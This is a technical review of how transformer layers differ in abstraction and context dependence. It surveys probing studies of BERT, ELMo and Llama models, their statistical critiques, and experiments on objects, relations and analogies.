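# Measuring hierarchical abstraction and context dependence across the layers of language models

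## What it means for a layer to be more abstract or more context-dependent

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every large language model, converts text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers with the same design, and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. Any specialization among the layers arises during training, which adjusts all their weights together, because engineers do not assign them separate functions. A common description is that the layers form a hierarchy, in which each layer represents something more abstract than the layer before it and draws on more of the surrounding text.

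A layer can become more abstract without becoming more context-dependent, and vice versa. Abstraction concerns which information a representation keeps and drops, while context dependence concerns where that information came from. A study can easily measure one and draw a conclusion about the other, so it helps to start with what a layer computes.

### One sentence, layer by layer

Jurafsky and Martin use the example sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up each token in a table. The entry for "chicken", called its embedding, is a vector that stays the same whatever text the word appears in. In the original transformer, this vector is 512 numbers long. The model also has to represent word order, and the simplest method is to add a second vector for each position in the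 text.

Every token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector in an attention step and again in a feed-forward step. A token's representation at a given layer is the vector at its position after that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it.

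The attention step computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer sums the value vectors using those weights. Suppose that at the word "it" the keys for "chicken" and "road" each score 2, and the other six words so far, including "it", score 0. Softmax then gives the two nouns a weight of about 0.36 each and every other word about 0.05. The layer multiplies the weighted sum by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at "it", which now carries information about both nouns. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned weights.

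The feed-forward step works on one position at a time:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector x by a weight matrix, adds a learned constant b₁, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). It then multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length and adds another learned constant, b₂. Neither this calculation nor the normalization that rescales the vector before each step uses any other position, so other tokens can influence a representation only through attention. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data flow in applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact but notes that some hybrid models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

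After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that, because the model is trained only to predict the next token, the residual stream represents the current token in early layers but usually represents the next one in the highest layers.

Decoders, the models that write text from left to right, block attention to later tokens, because predicting the next word would be trivial if the model could see it. The representation of token i can therefore depend only on tokens up to and including i. In a decoder, the representation of "it" is identical at every layer whether the sentence ends in "tired" or "wide". The ending determines whether "it" means the chicken or the road, but only representations from that ending onward can reflect this. Only the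 last token's representation can contain information about the whole input, so *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses it to represent a text. BERT, the Google model behind much of the early research on layers, doesn't block attention to later tokens, so each token's representation can draw on context from both sides.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less obvious limit. An attention head in layer 3 can take from earlier tokens only what their residual streams contain at that depth. If the sarcasm of an earlier phrase first appears in the output of layer 10, later tokens cannot use it before layer 11. Attention in the first layer can reach as far back as attention in the last, but the information it reads is less processed.

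### The hierarchy claim and its source in image networks

The usual claim is that early layers process syntax, middle layers begin to handle meaning, and late layers integrate information widely (Bogdan, 2025, *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*). An early version appears in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which examined language models of three designs, one of them a transformer. It reported word form at the embedding layer, local syntax in the lower layers, and longer-range relations such as coreference (which noun a pronoun stands for) in the upper layers. In October 2026, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* still gave the claim as background: "Early layers process syntactic structure; later layers encode increasingly abstract semantic content."

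Papers differ somewhat on which layers handle which kinds of information, so the middle layers can be associated with grammar in one paper and meaning in another. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* puts syntax early, but *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) gives a finer sequence that runs from parts of speech through parsing, named entities and semantic roles (who did what to whom) to coreference.

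Bogdan suspects that the idea came from the hierarchies common in other kinds of machine learning, and Peters and colleagues explicitly compare their result to image networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which they cite, Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs and traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varied poses. Slightly shifting or enlarging a picture changed the first layer's vector dramatically but the top layer's much less.

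The analogy has a weak joint. A convolutional network applies small filters, each covering a patch of the layer below, so a unit higher up necessarily covers more of the picture. Breadth grows with depth by construction, whether or not abstraction does. Peters and colleagues had to build their convolutional language model 16 layers deep to give its top layer a wide view, while their transformer had six layers and could refer directly to earlier tokens from the start. An ordinary transformer does not force breadth and depth to rise together. (Some models do include sliding-window layers, which block attention beyond a fixed distance, and in a stack of those the reach again widens layer by layer.)

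### What experimenters count as abstract

Broadly, an abstract representation keeps what different inputs share and drops their surface differences. Experiments test for this in several ways, and a layer can pass one test while failing another.

The most direct test of abstraction is invariance to wording. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) studied small transformers that filled in missing parts of artificial scenes, and looked for different tokens with the same meaning whose vectors converged partway through the network. Later steps can then treat those tokens alike. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to programs, comparing representations before and after variables are renamed. For ordinary text, one can compare a word with its translation. A layer that gave every input the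 same vector would also pass this test perfectly, so a second test must show that inputs with different meanings have different vectors.

Bogdan instead ranks abstraction by the size of the unit, moving from single objects to relations between two objects and then to analogies among four, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". This scale also varies context, because larger units span more words. In a decoder, no representation at the word "seed" can reflect the four-part analogy, because the model has not yet processed the other three parts. If analogies appear in deeper layers than objects do, the cause could be greater abstraction or the need to combine information from more words.

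Abstraction can also refer to category level. "Fruit" is more abstract than "apple", and "food" is more abstract than "fruit", though all three can describe a single word. Bogdan's object tests come close to measuring this, since they check whether the representation of "apple" in the two-word text "An apple" reveals features that people list for apples, such as being edible. A strict test would compare the depths at which successive category levels become readable.

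The last sense is generalization to new cases. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's frozen representations, on one kind of input and then test it on another. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this with two patterns. The right answer repeats the token in role A in the ABA pattern and the token in role B in the ABB pattern. The paper trains a probe on ABA examples alone to detect when a given token is the right answer. On ABB examples, the probe still tracks role A in the early layers but tracks the right answer in the later ones. By this test, the early layers already represent something abstract, the token's role, independently of which pattern applies.

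### How much context, and how far back

"Uses more context" can also mean two things. Context dependence is how much a token's representation changes when the other tokens change. Context reach is how far back in the text a change still has an effect. In "river bank", the word "river" changes the sense of "bank" from one word away, while the language of a document's opening page might shift a representation only slightly from thousands of tokens away. Researchers at Google DeepMind test reach by deleting everything except the last few tokens before a word and comparing the residual stream at each layer with the one from the full text. The lower extreme is what Elhage and colleagues call a zero-layer transformer, which goes straight from embedding to prediction and can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

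Neither quantity determines how abstract a representation is. The fact that an apple is a fruit is abstract information, but it can be inferred from the word "apple" alone. A feed-forward step could add it without using any other token, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists retrieving facts among the things these steps often do. Conversely, if a model has to repeat a password that appeared 100 words earlier, it needs the exact string from that context, and any abstraction would make the answer wrong.

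A single model can also use earlier text at different levels of abstraction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some attention heads copy exact tokens from earlier text, while others copy the meaning of whole words, as translation requires. Grammar is another reason to doubt that context dependence and abstraction are the same, since it can depend on distant words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". *What do you learn from context?* (2019) reports that context improved results more on syntactic tasks than on semantic ones, the reverse of what one would expect if context dependence and abstraction were the same. That result is suggestive at best, because a word on its own already carries much of its meaning, which leaves less for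 context to add.

### What each picture predicts

If every layer builds on the one before, a direct measure of abstraction, such as the similarity between a layer's representations of a sentence and its translation, should rise through the final layer. The accuracy of a probe for one particular property should instead rise as the layers approach that property's level of abstraction and fall as they move past it. Bogdan interprets an early peak for the features of single objects this way. A peak in one probe's curve is therefore compatible with a steady rise in abstraction, so researchers need to compare the order in which probes for several properties peak.

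In a rival account, the model goes from words to meaning and back to words. It has to output a specific token, and a French text needs a French continuation, so invariance to language should peak somewhere in the middle layers and drop toward the end. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, summarize a four-stage version in which the model joins word fragments into coherent units, builds features from them, converts the features into predictions, and sharpens the predictions. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) and Cheng and colleagues both place abstraction in the middle layers, but the 2026 paper describes the representations there as lower-dimensional, while Cheng and colleagues identify the phase by a peak in dimension.

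This picture also separates the two properties more cleanly than the others do. After "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too", the last layer has to favor a particular word, perhaps "tired". That word is as concrete as anything in the input, but the choice depends on words from the start of the sentence. If abstraction and context dependence are separate properties, abstraction can fall near the output while context dependence stays high, rather than both curves having to fall together.

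Several peaks would mean that the layers do not follow a single scale of abstraction. Bogdan found double peaks in an 80-layer model and speculates that it may contain two hierarchies, one building the meaning of short stretches of text and another drawing on the wider context. A peak in one curve could be noise, so the same peaks would have to recur across different tasks to support this interpretation.

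The layers may also have no fixed order. Since the residual stream preserves what earlier layers added, a property could become readable early and stay readable to the end, giving a plateau, or the peaks could come in a different order for each task and model. Kowshik and Loftus describe experiments in which models still worked after middle layers were deleted or swapped, which would be odd if each layer depended closely on the one before. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found information spread over more layers than the peaks suggest. Even an almost flat curve has a highest point, so the peak layer means little without the height of the curve on either side.

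## Probing classifiers: at which layer grammar and meaning can be read out

Most of the evidence for an order among layers comes from probes. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher takes thousands of sentences in which human annotators have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through a language model, and saves the vector at each word after, say, layer 5. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors and scores it on sentences it has not seen. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The language model's weights stay frozen, since training them would change its representations to suit the task.

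The simplest probe is linear. It computes one score per label from the vector h, using Ah + b, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the matrix A and the constants b. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more ReLU steps, much like the feed-forward step in a transformer layer, so it can find patterns that no weighted sum captures.

### When the probe learns the task itself

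That extra power can make a probe's accuracy misleading. The vector at "dog" usually still identifies the word, so a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun. Its accuracy then reflects the training labels more than anything the language model computed. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English. They assigned each distinct word a random tag from the 45 real ones and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

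They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model that used two recurrent layers instead of attention, and compared it with a similar network with random weights.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy (%) | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

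On layer 1, the MLP probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it also predicted 92.8% of the random tags correctly, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, while reducing its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 percentage points.

The two ELMo rows show a problem with comparing layers, because the ranking depends on the measure. Layer 1 has higher part-of-speech accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is easier to read from the layer nearer the input. Even the untrained network supports 96.3% accuracy, presumably because most words have one usual part of speech. A half-point accuracy gap between two layers is therefore weak evidence by itself that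 one represents parts of speech better.

*Conditional probing* (2021) deals with this advantage of early layers differently. It trains one probe on a word's embedding and another on the embedding joined to a deeper layer's vector, and counts only the second probe's improvement over the first. The deeper layer is therefore not penalized for discarding the word's identity, as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains. By this measure, usable part-of-speech information persists much deeper into ELMo and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) than researchers had thought.

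Some papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its control tag never changes, so the control may be a trivial task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so it questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that counts the bits needed to transmit the labels given the representations, so that the measure includes the probe's complexity. Controls are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns one random label to all states at the same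 position in a chain of reasoning, to check that its probes detect more than position.

All of these methods share a more basic limit. A model's layers cannot add to the information a sentence already contains and can only make it easier to extract. A probe's results across layers therefore show how easily the information can be extracted at each layer, but not whether the model uses it.

### The order found in BERT in 2019

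The best-known ordering of grammar and meaning across layers comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, by Tenney, Das and Pavlick. The title refers to older language software, which ran separate programs in sequence to tag parts of speech, then parse the sentence, then identify names, roles and references. The paper tested whether training had produced the same steps in BERT, which was not designed to follow them.

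Its method, edge probing, puts every task into one format. The probe takes the vectors for one or two spans of text and predicts a label for the span, or for the relation between the pair. For "chopped" and "the onion" in "The chef chopped the onion", the correct label is that the onion is the thing acted on. The probe gets no vectors from outside the spans, so if the label depends on the rest of the sentence, BERT's attention must already have added that information to the span vectors.

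Three of the eight tasks are grammatical: parts of speech, constituents (phrases) and dependencies, which link a word to the word it modifies or completes. The other five, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles and relation classification, have more to do with meaning. Proto-roles are finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose. Relation classification labels the connection between two nouns, for instance as cause and effect.

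To locate a task, Tenney and colleagues first let the probe read a blend of all the layers:

hᵢ = γ Σ s(ℓ) hᵢ(ℓ)

Here hᵢ(ℓ) is the representation of token i after layer ℓ, with layer 0 as the embedding, and the sum runs over every layer. The mixing weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. The probe learns these weights during its own training, so a large weight suggests a useful layer. Their average position is the center of gravity:

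center of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

Mixing weights do not reveal how many layers a correct answer needs. For that, the paper trained a separate probe for each depth, giving probe ℓ access to layers 0 through ℓ, and recorded how much each additional layer improved the score:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums starting at layer 1

Suppose a probe scores 60 from the embeddings alone, then 70, 85 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 become available. The improvements are 10, 15 and 5, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 5) / 30 = 55 / 30, or about 1.83. The 60 points from the embeddings and the 10 points that no layer supplies do not count.

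In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures placed parts of speech first and coreference last, with constituents before dependencies. The 12-layer version showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

The two measures agreed much less on which layers matter for each task. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since many cases can be guessed from shallow statistics and only the hard ones need more layers. For example, the embeddings alone gave the right part of speech for 89% of words. An expected layer is therefore an average that depends on the mix of easy and hard examples in the test set.

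Grammar was also easier to localize than meaning. The weights for grammatical tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for proto-roles and relations were close to uniform. Scores on these two tasks rose gradually through nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or meaning is inherently harder to localize.

Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labeled "toronto" as a place. At deeper layers, the semantic-role probe identified it as the thing that someone "smoked", and the entity label then switched from place to organization (the sports team). A classical pipeline would have fixed the entity label first and could not have revised it. The example comes from sentences selected for their ambiguity, so it shows that such revisions occur but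 not how often.

Mixing weights have proved the less reliable of the two measures. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) points out that in XLNet, a model of BERT's generation, the embedding vectors are far shorter than those of the other layers, so a large weight on them does not necessarily mean they carry much information. This objection does not apply to BERT, whose vectors have roughly the same length at every layer. But *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports nearly uniform mixing weights across 247 tasks on the grammar of single words. In multilingual BERT, the largest weight was never more than 2.22 times the smallest. Among the 50 most uneven tasks, the higher layers got more weight, which does not fit the idea that low-level tasks belong to low layers.

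### Span length as a rival explanation

A part-of-speech tag covers one word, while a pronoun and its noun may be a dozen words apart. The 2019 order therefore runs roughly from short spans to long ones as well as from grammar to meaning. Span length and abstraction also rise together in Bogdan's scale from objects to analogies.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tried to separate the effect of the task from that of context length. They repeated the expected-layer measurements on the 12-layer BERT for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. For each test example they measured context length, the distance from the start of the earliest span to the end of the last, and grouped the examples into ranges three tokens wide. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relation classification, the expected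 layer rose as longer examples entered the test set, even though the task stayed the same.

Length can even reverse the order of two tasks. Take two invented ones:

| | Expected layer, short spans | Expected layer, long spans | Share of long spans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 | 6 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Task B | 4 | 7 | 20% | 4.6 |

Task A needs fewer layers than task B for both short examples (3 against 4) and long ones (6 against 7). Its average is still higher, because 80% of its examples are long, compared with 20% of task B's (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4, against 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6). This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The calculation assumes that the layers raise the score by the same total in every group; otherwise, groups with larger gains would count for more.

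Slobodkin and colleagues found that two real tasks, dependencies and named entities, can behave this way. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of lengths, but a higher one when the researchers used only dependencies of nine tokens or more and only entities of three to five. When they gave both tasks in a pair the same mix of lengths, the difference in expected layer grew more than fiftyfold for one pair, a change of 1.24 layers, and shrank by 86% for another. By varying the mix separately for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

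Varying the lengths can produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, or about 4%, and some of those require a different and probably unrealistic mix of lengths for each task. For dependencies and entities, controlling for length restores the classical order, with dependencies first. The objection still defeats the original inference, because expected layers can't reveal a sequence of processing steps unless the lengths are matched first. Even matched tasks differ in other ways, such as the number of possible labels.

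### The same property at two depths

A cleaner approach keeps the property fixed and varies only whether context is needed to identify it. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) does this with subjects and objects. In "The chef chopped the onion", a reader can almost tell which noun is the subject from the words alone, because chefs chop things and onions don't. In "The onion chopped the chef", only the word order shows who did the chopping.

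The researchers trained a probe at each layer of BERT and GPT-2, using 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary text. They then divided the test nouns by whether a probe on the bare embedding already guessed the role correctly. Accuracy was high at every layer for nouns in their usual role. For nouns in an unusual role, probes on the early layers predicted the usual role instead, and the correct role became readable only gradually over the first half of the network. Because most nouns in ordinary text appear in their usual role, an average over all nouns would have shown high accuracy at every layer and hidden this change.

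Two further tests traced the change to word order. When Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object of a sentence without changing its words, the higher layers clearly distinguished the two versions. When they scrambled the words, moving none by more than two places, probes trained on the scrambled text did little better than chance on nouns in unusual roles.

"Subject" is equally abstract whether the noun is "chef" or "onion", but probes can read it from the embedding when the answer doesn't need context, and only from the middle of the network when it does. At least for this property, depth follows the use of context more closely than the level of abstraction. The probes on early layers seem to have detected something like animacy (whether a noun names a living thing), which usually goes with the role, rather than the role itself. This makes early peaks in other probing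 studies harder to trust, because any of them could reflect a similar stand-in.

### Testing the order statistically

Niu, Lu and Penn's *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) reanalyzed the published 2019 results. Across the eight tasks, position in the pipeline correlated very strongly with expected layer (r = 0.93), but only weakly and not significantly with center of gravity (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). Pipeline position also correlated strongly and negatively with how sharply a task's improvements concentrated on particular layers (r = −0.87), so the tasks that appeared late tended to be those whose improvements were spread across more layers.

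A task can have a high expected layer without a large gain at any late layer, because many small gains across the later layers also raise it. In a 24-layer model, a task that improves by the same amount at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, the midpoint. On all eight tasks, BERT's largest single gain came within the first four layers, and on six it came at the first. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, grammatical and semantic information being present in parallel throughout the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

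They also tested another 2019 study of BERT, by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had placed surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. That study used ten tasks on whole sentences, such as counting the words or spotting two that had been swapped. The agreement between each task's best layer and its supposed level was moderate, with a Kendall's τ of 0.60 (1 means that two orders match perfectly). Without the two surface tasks, it fell to 0.27. Some margins were tiny, such as the 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 in identifying the main verb's tense.

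The labels may partly explain this failure. The study classified tense and the number of the subject and object (singular or plural) as semantic, but Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. If they are counted as grammatical, the grammatical tasks peak at layers 6 to 9 and the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. That looks more like the claimed order, but two semantic tasks are too few to establish it.

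Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc. For each sentence, it learns one set of weights over the tokens within every layer and another over the layers, and it classifies the weighted sum. They trained it on the ten tasks from 20 random starting points, recording the weights on each of 30 passes through the data. The probe again favored low layers for the surface tasks, and syntax and semantics were again hard to separate (τ = 0.13). The preferred layer varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task, and also changed with the random start.

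The preferred tokens were much steadier. For tense, the probe put its weight on the verb or its ending at almost every layer, and for the number of the subject it picked out the subject noun. The exception was the task of predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, where the weight on prepositions peaked on average at layer 3.2 and the weight on nouns at 7.3. Words at the same level of the pipeline therefore stood out at quite different layers. Researchers dispute how much such learned weights explain, and the same doubt applies to GridLoc.

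Ordinary probes also suggest differences within a single task. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* found roughly the classical order of tasks in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, then examined the 1,720 words that at least one of its 26 part-of-speech probes had mislabeled. Scores for closed classes, such as determiners, rose until about layer 6 and then held steady. Verbs kept improving for longer than nouns did, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognize in the later layers, so a single peak for "parts of speech" averages over different trends.

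### How much of the 2019 order holds in newer work

The broad claim that probes read syntax best in the middle layers has held up better than the more detailed claim that the layers form a strict pipeline. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Among the 56 that reported where probes read syntax best, the middle layers were the most common answer. These studies typically described syntax as stronger there, without claiming that it was absent elsewhere, and they drew the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. Graichen and colleagues favor a gradual, overlapping change across layers over a strict pipeline.

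The agreement among the 56 studies is not fully independent, because many of them test the same models and the same language. BERT alone supplies 30% of all the results in the review, BERT and its variants together supply 58%, and 69% of the articles cover only English. The review also found that, in tests of their output, models did worse on phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning, yet probes succeeded about equally often across all phenomena. A probe's success therefore appears to be a poor guide to how well a model handles the phenomenon being probed.

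In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) went beyond BERT and tested 25 models across six languages. The largest, Llama 3.1, has 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They trained one probe to identify a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and another to identify its inflection (past tense). In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in the earliest layers, and accuracy declined with depth, though less in large decoders than in BERT-style models. In Turkish, whose words take many endings, accuracy fell from 95% to 25%.

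This fits the idea that early layers hold the most information about the particular word and later layers lose some of it. But measured against the control tasks, selectivity for lexemes was near zero at every depth, so the probes may have been memorizing words. The test itself partly causes this low selectivity, because the form "walked" almost determines the lexeme "walk", which makes the real task nearly as much of a lookup as the random one. Li and Subramani add that the probes must choose among far more lexemes than inflections, which could explain some of the decline.

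Probe accuracy for inflection had no clear peak across the layers. In English, it stayed between about 90% and 100% from the first layer to the last, and selectivity was clearly positive, at 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. Most of the other languages looked similar. If grammatical information in general were concentrated in the middle layers, accuracy should have risen toward them. However, an English past tense is usually visible in the word's ending, so a probe can detect it with little context. Identifying the subject of "The onion chopped the chef" is also a matter of grammar, but a probe can do it only after several layers of attention.

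The step from syntax to semantics remains the most contested part. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it "the emergent consensus" and partially confirms it with geometric methods. Some of the newest support comes from Gerald Penn, a co-author of the GridLoc paper, and his colleagues. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) uses no probes. For each token in a text, it measures how closely the token's vector matches the direction of the other tokens' vectors, and checks whether that similarity predicts those vectors' lengths. A token is a repelling magnet if vectors pointing the same way tend to be shorter, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be longer. In the early layers of all five models tested, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was", but this pattern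 faded in deeper layers.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the magnets matter by setting the magnets' vectors to zero in versions of BERT trained for specific tasks. Removing the strong repelling magnets at layer 2 cut part-of-speech accuracy to 11%, compared with 79% after removing the same number of random tokens. Sentiment accuracy differed little, at 81% compared with 84%. At layer 12, removing the attracting magnets cut sentiment accuracy to 70%, compared with 90% for random tokens, but left part-of-speech accuracy at 90%, compared with 93%.

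These effects are larger than any half-point gap between probes, and they suggest that BERT depends on grammatical words early. They are weaker evidence for a general order. Removing the magnets at layer 1 also lowered sentiment accuracy to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the early layers matter for meaning too. The two tasks also differ in scope as much as in linguistic level, because tagging labels every word while sentiment classification gives the whole text one label. In the four other models, the late magnets did not separate function words from content words, and Liu and colleagues ran no removal experiments on those models.

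In transformers, information about the particular word tends to be easiest to read out near the input, and grammar that depends on other words tends to become readable toward the middle layers. Meaning has no comparably stable place, and the 2019 measurements already showed it spread across most of the layers. The stricter five-step sequence from parts of speech to coreference does not hold for transformers in general.

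## Probing objects, relations and analogies in one model

The studies of BERT compared tasks from separate annotated datasets, so the tasks differed in their sentences and labels as well as their level of meaning. Bogdan compared levels more directly by using the same model and type of probe for everything from single objects to analogies. If the layers form a single hierarchy of abstraction, larger units should be easiest to decode at deeper layers.

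### From "An apple" to a four-part analogy

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model from Meta. Most of the probes were support vector machines, which separate two groups of vectors by the widest possible margin. For ratings on a scale, Bogdan used ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a number.

| Unit | Example text | What the probe predicts | Material | Peak layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
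| One object | "An apple" | Whether the object has a feature, such as being edible | 300 objects, 20 features | 2–7 |
| Object and scene | "In a farm, a tractor" | How likely people think it is to find the object there | 342 pairs | About 11 |
| Two objects | "A church and organ" | How closely people think the two are related | 60 pairs, in both orders | 8–12 |
| Food and animal | "A leaf and a deer" | Whether the animal would eat the food | Plants and meat, herbivores and carnivores | About 10 |
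| Four objects | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | Whether the analogy is valid | 50 analogies and their variants | 10–15 |

For the object features, Bogdan trained one classifier per feature on five-sixths of the objects, tested it on the rest, and rotated the split until every object had been in a test set. Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7, fell, and rose slightly at the very end, which Bogdan attributes to the model returning to representations of particular words. Accuracy was not highest at the embedding, perhaps because the tokenizer splits some words into pieces that the first layers must join.

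A relation probe could succeed without detecting a relation. If tractors got high ratings in most scenes, it could learn to score tractors high. Bogdan therefore kept all pairs containing a given object together in either the training set or the test set. The food test was stricter because its probe trained on herbivores and was tested on carnivores, or the reverse. A probe that had learned from deer and rabbits to classify leaves as food would then be wrong about lions. For this test, Bogdan also had to rescale the activations relative to each food.

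The analogies came from chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Each had four valid forms. For example, "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" stays valid if the two pairs trade places, if both pairs are reversed, or if both changes are made. Bogdan made easy invalid versions by swapping the second and fourth words, as in "Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree". One mismatched pair is enough to reject these. The hard versions swap the third and fourth words, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both pairs are still related, but one runs from young to grown and the other from grown to young, so finding the error requires comparing them.

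Bogdan concludes that rejecting the hard versions requires all four items, which may be slightly too strong. Things grow from seeds and eggs but not from chickens, so comparing the first word with the third could be enough in this example. A probe could then detect many hard invalid analogies through a relation between two words, much like the relations tested earlier.

The depth results fit the ladder, although the last step is small. On the analogy texts themselves, a probe at the second word best distinguished "seed and tree" from "seed and chicken" at about layer 10. At the fourth word, accuracy peaked around layer 12 for the easy invalid versions and similarly late for the hard ones. Bogdan's brief grammar tests fit less neatly, and Bogdan considered them inconclusive. Tense was easiest to read in layers 3 to 5, the same depth as object features, but the difference between simple and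 perfect tenses became easier to read until layer 14 and then leveled off.

### Burying the words under filler

For these short texts, the peak never fell in the second half of the model. To see what the deeper layers represent, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the target. The filler was the same in every text, a vague passage about pondering an issue that ended in the word "explore". When the text began "A church and organ are here", the probe had to predict whether the church and the organ were related using only the vector at "explore".

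Accuracy stayed well above chance, but objects, relations and analogies all became most readable in deeper layers. Putting the same filler before the target had almost no effect on accuracy. The shift therefore comes from the distance between the target and the later, probed word, not from the length of the text.

This is a problem for the idea that depth measures abstraction. Adding 100 words of filler changes which layer best represents whether an apple is edible, but it doesn't change how abstract that property is. Some delay is to be expected, though, since attention at "explore" can't retrieve the relation between the church and the organ until earlier layers have computed it.

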